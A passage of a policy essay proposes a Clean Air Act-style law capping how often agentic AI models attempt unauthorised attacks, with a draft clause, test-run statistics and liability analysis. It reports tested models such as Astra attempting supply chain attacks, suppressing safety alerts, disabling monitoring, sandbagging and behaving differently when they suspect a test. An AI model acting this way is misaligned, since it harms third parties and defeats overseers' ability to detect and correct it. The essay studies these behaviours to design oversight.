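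On ordinary work, however, Astra did better than Sol. In Astra's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks, OpenAI reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts as 34 and 73, which for Astra is about one flag per 1,600 tasks. By AISI's measure, Astra is almost five times as dangerous as Sol. Both results may be right, because OpenAI's simulation covered mostly routine work and AISI's covered situations in which every permitted approach had failed. If a legislature wrote one of these tests into law, its choice of test would determine which model looked safer.

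Part of reliable shutdown is easy to test. An inspector can order a drill and time how long a developer takes to stop every copy of a model it controls. It is harder to test whether the model would interfere with shutdown, because the test must make interference possible and helpful for finishing the model's task. One reason to test for interference is an OpenAI report from October 2026, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), on the suppression of safety alerts and the disabling of monitoring. No evaluator has yet turned such a test into an accepted score that a statute could use.

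Absence of deception is the hardest of these properties to legislate, because a model that successfully deceives its evaluators gets the same result as an honest one. AISI has compared ten methods for detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by a model. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested four models for sabotage of safety research and confirmed none, but two often refused to take part in the research. Evaluators can also read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, though OpenAI says auditors need techniques beyond this. A law could require developers to run such checks, but nobody could yet defend a numerical limit on deception.

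### A draft clause

Suppose a legislature adopted AISI's test and demanded the same percentage cut from AI developers that Congress demanded from carmakers:

29 × (1 − 0.90) = 2.9 percent

The table gives a possible clause and the case that each part comes from.

| Part | Draft rule | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Target and date | From 1 January 2029, every frontier model on sale as an agent must attempt an out-of-scope attack in no more than 2.9 percent of test runs | The 90 percent cut and statutory date of the 1970 Clean Air Act |
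| Independent assessor | A body outside the industry writes the scenarios, keeps them secret, runs the test and checks models in ordinary use | The National Academy's studies of car technology, and road tests of diesels |
| Suspension clause | The regulator may postpone the limit once, by a year, if a developer proves good faith and the lack of an effective method; only the legislature may postpone it further | The 1970 Act, and the airbag rule as a warning |
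| Interim standard | During a postponement, the developer may offer the model only to approved users whose use it monitors | The stricter 1975 limits for California, which brought catalysts into use on part of the fleet |
| Penalty | A fixed charge for each day that a failing model is on sale, set above the likely cost of complying | California's $5,000 for each missing electric car |

The legislature could turn the clause into a gate by dropping the date and the daily charge and forbidding the release of any new model that had not passed. This threat would probably be more believable than the one Chrysler faced in 1973. A carmaker without a certificate had nothing to sell, but a developer could keep selling its previous model, so the regulator could refuse a release without closing the company.

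The legislature would have to decide whose instructions the model receives in the test. Adding one sentence to the instructions reduced Astra's attacks from 52 percent of runs to 8 percent in the ten worst scenarios, a cut of about 84 percent. A developer allowed to write the instructions could therefore achieve most of the required reduction quickly. This would improve the test score, but it would make customers' agents safer only if they received the same sentence. An assessor could instead test the model with instructions copied from ordinary customers, including careless ones.

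The law would also have to specify whether to test the model alone or with the safeguards around it. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) argues that the whole running system should be responsible for safety, because the software around a model can block an action even if the model attempts it. The paper classifies 52 incidents by which layer of that software could have prevented or limited each one. Classifying incidents this way was likely to favour outside controls, but the EPA also tested the whole system when it measured car exhaust after it had passed through the catalyst. However, people can remove safeguards, for example by downloading a model and running it without them. A strict limit for the complete product and a looser one for the bare model would give developers a reason to work on both.

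GPT-5.5 appears to meet the 2.9 percent limit already, perhaps partly because it is less capable of such an attack. A developer could therefore comply by selling a weaker model. Carmakers could likewise have met the 1970 limits with very slow cars, but few people would have bought them. The clause forces new technology only if customers insist on more capable models, as they do now.

### How many test runs would be needed

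A model that attempts no attacks in 20 runs has not shown that its rate is zero. If its true rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask for 95 percent confidence, so they look for the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

An assessor therefore needs about 3/0.029, or 103, clean runs to show that the rate is below 2.9 percent. The next table gives the number of runs needed for two stricter limits, assuming that each run costs $10 and that the tested situation comes up a million times a day in real use.

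| Limit | Clean runs needed | Cost of the test | Attacks in real use at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 percent | About 103 | About $1,000 | 29,000 a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $300,000 | 100 a day |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | $3 billion | 1 every 100 days |

A limit of 2.9 percent would therefore cost little to check, but it would still permit many attacks if such situations were common. Automated testing could check a limit of one in 10,000, since OpenAI's simulation used more than 54,000 tasks. It could not check the strictest limit, partly because of the cost but mainly because nobody could write 300 million realistic scenarios that differed enough to be worth running.

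A rule that allowed no failures at all would also be a poor test. A model with a true failure rate of 1 percent, about a third of the limit, would complete 103 runs without a failure only 36 percent of the time. With 500 runs, the assessor could allow up to eight failures and still be 95 percent confident that the rate was below 2.9 percent. The same model would then pass about 93 percent of the time, so developers would have good reason to prefer the longer test.

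The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but repeated runs of one scenario may not be. If a model behaved identically in every run of the same scenario, an assessor would learn no more from AISI's 500 runs than from 100, slightly fewer than the 103 needed. Retakes would also weaken the test. A model with a true rate of 3 percent has about a 4 percent chance of 103 clean runs. If the developer could submit ten slightly different versions, the chance of at least one passing would rise to about 36 percent. The clause should limit retakes or require each one to be longer than the last.

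### Who should bear the duty

Many companies build products on models that another company has trained. A law could put the safety duty on the developer, on the company that adapts the model, or on both. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, recommend regulating uses and their effects instead of models. They argue that rules for models end up covering everything in little depth, and that evaluators have no clear task to test a model on. The same model may write children's stories and draft legal documents, and the dangers of those two uses have little in common.

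Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, give a reason not to leave the developer out. In their model, a developer first brings a product to some level of safety, and an adapter then improves it for a particular use. The two share the revenue, which rises with safety. A simple case of their equations shows what can go wrong. Suppose each company earns 1 for every unit of safety in the final product, and its costs grow with the square of what it adds:

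profit = final safety − ½ × (safety the company adds)²

| Rule | Developer adds | Adapter adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Adapter must reach 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| Adapter must reach 2.4 | 0.21 | 2.19 | 2.4 | 2.38 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 1.2 and adapter 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.68 | 1.68 |

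Without a rule, each company adds 1 unit of safety. When the law requires only the adapter to bring the product up to 1.8, the developer can stop spending on safety, because the adapter must make up the difference to sell anything. The product ends up less safe than with no law. A rule set below what companies already do can therefore reduce their effort as well as cap it. A strict rule for the adapter alone does raise safety, but the developer takes nearly all the profit. With duties on both, safety rises and both companies earn more than with no rule, because each can rely on the other to do its part.

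The result depends on customers paying more for a safer product and on a regulator that can measure safety and always enforces the rule. This example also fixes each company's share of the revenue, whereas Laufer and colleagues let the companies bargain over it. The model is still a good reason to be wary of weak rules that apply only to adapters. The company that must comply may not be the one that can solve the problem, as with refiners and cellulosic biofuel.

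Wang and colleagues' objection is weaker for unauthorised attacks than for most AI risks, because breaking into a stranger's computer is harmful whatever the agent was meant to be doing. The draft clause should therefore bind the developer, and it should also forbid adapters to remove the safeguards. Wang and colleagues want regulators to consider the whole chain of companies behind a use, so they might accept the duty on adapters more readily than the one on developers.

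### Objections to forcing AI safety technology

Catalysts already worked in chemical plants when Congress acted, and critics of an AI mandate can argue that safety researchers have nothing comparable to scale up. Whether they are right depends on the target. For out-of-scope attacks, developers have several partial methods, including clearer instructions, restricted internet access, monitoring, and classifiers that block dangerous requests. Combining these could probably get them well below 29 percent, so the clause resembles the early scrubber limit, which relied on equipment that existed but worked badly. But nobody has a prototype for proving that a system far more capable than people will stay under control. Regulators would probably waive a dated target for that every year, as they did with the cellulosic mandate. A gate would prohibit such systems until someone found a method, which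 the people who signed the Statement on Superintelligence would consider a success.

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, is harder to answer. A model may come to recognise tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write their defeat device. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent confined to a test environment had worked out the Institute's name and identified a member of staff. Astra often wrote about whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes gave this as a reason to attack. It also dismissed a 64-character code as fake after miscounting it as 63 characters.

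A model may therefore behave better in a test because it detects an evaluator, or worse because it concludes that no real person will suffer. Souly and colleagues think awareness of being tested may explain part of the increase from Sol to Astra, but they could not tell how much. They made the simulation more realistic, for example by letting the simulating model go back and correct its mistakes, and looked for every passage in which Astra questioned whether its surroundings were real. An assessor could do both and require developers to report how often their models suspect a test. The best check is to compare test results with records of ordinary use, as regulators did with trucks and later with cars. This would require access to customers' data, under rules that protect their privacy.

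AI models also change much faster than cars did. If the law required a 90 percent cut from each developer's latest model, a developer with a badly behaved model would get an easier limit than a careful one. The EPA avoided this problem by converting Congress's percentages into grams per mile, and the draft clause avoids it by setting a single limit of 2.9 percent for all developers. But the scenarios have to change, because models will learn the old ones and become capable of attacks that the old ones don't cover. Each time the assessor writes a new set, it could run several older models on both sets and adjust the limit to keep the standard equally strict. Developers would argue about every adjustment, much as carmakers argued about deterioration factors.

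Governments may not have enough experts for this. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists reliable evaluation, verification of a model's properties and trustworthy audits among the unsolved problems. It adds that officials often lack the information to judge whether a policy would work. Even AISI, which has more expertise than most public bodies, let agents reach real targets in July 2026. The EPA's first analysis of the car limits was weak too, but it improved within a year, and independent suppliers gave the agency evidence that it could not easily get from carmakers. Outside testing firms could give regulators similar evidence about AI if the law guaranteed them access to the models and someone other than the developer paid them.

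Strict rules could also help foreign competitors. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened network access and permissions across its research systems while its largest training run was paused. A law requiring such work would take time and money that foreign rivals without the same duty would save. Within the country, the law can apply to every model on sale, wherever the developer is based, just as Honda and Volvo had to meet the American car limits. Arbel points out that Asian manufacturers redesigned their appliances to qualify for American energy-efficiency incentives, and he expects a tax reduction for certified AI to have a similar effect. Neither approach would cover models that foreign companies sell only at home or models that anyone can download, so a government would need agreements with other countries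 for those.

Finally, a deadline makes sense only if society can bear the harm done before it arrives. Until 1981, when new cars met most of the limits, Americans breathed dirtier air than Congress had promised them. If an AI system helped someone start an epidemic, no later standard could undo the harm. The risk of irreversible harm is the best argument for a gate, and for placing it early. A gate before release would not have stopped the OpenAI model that reached outside systems in the summer of 2026, because that model was still unreleased. OpenAI now requires safeguards for Astra during development as well as before deployment, against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model.

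But the disasters that most need a gate are too rare to measure by counting failures. An assessor can check a limit of 2.9 percent with about a hundred runs, but could never complete the 300 million needed to check a far lower one. A gate against catastrophe would therefore have to rely on a safety case, with test results as only part of the evidence. The legislature would have to decide who could reject that case.
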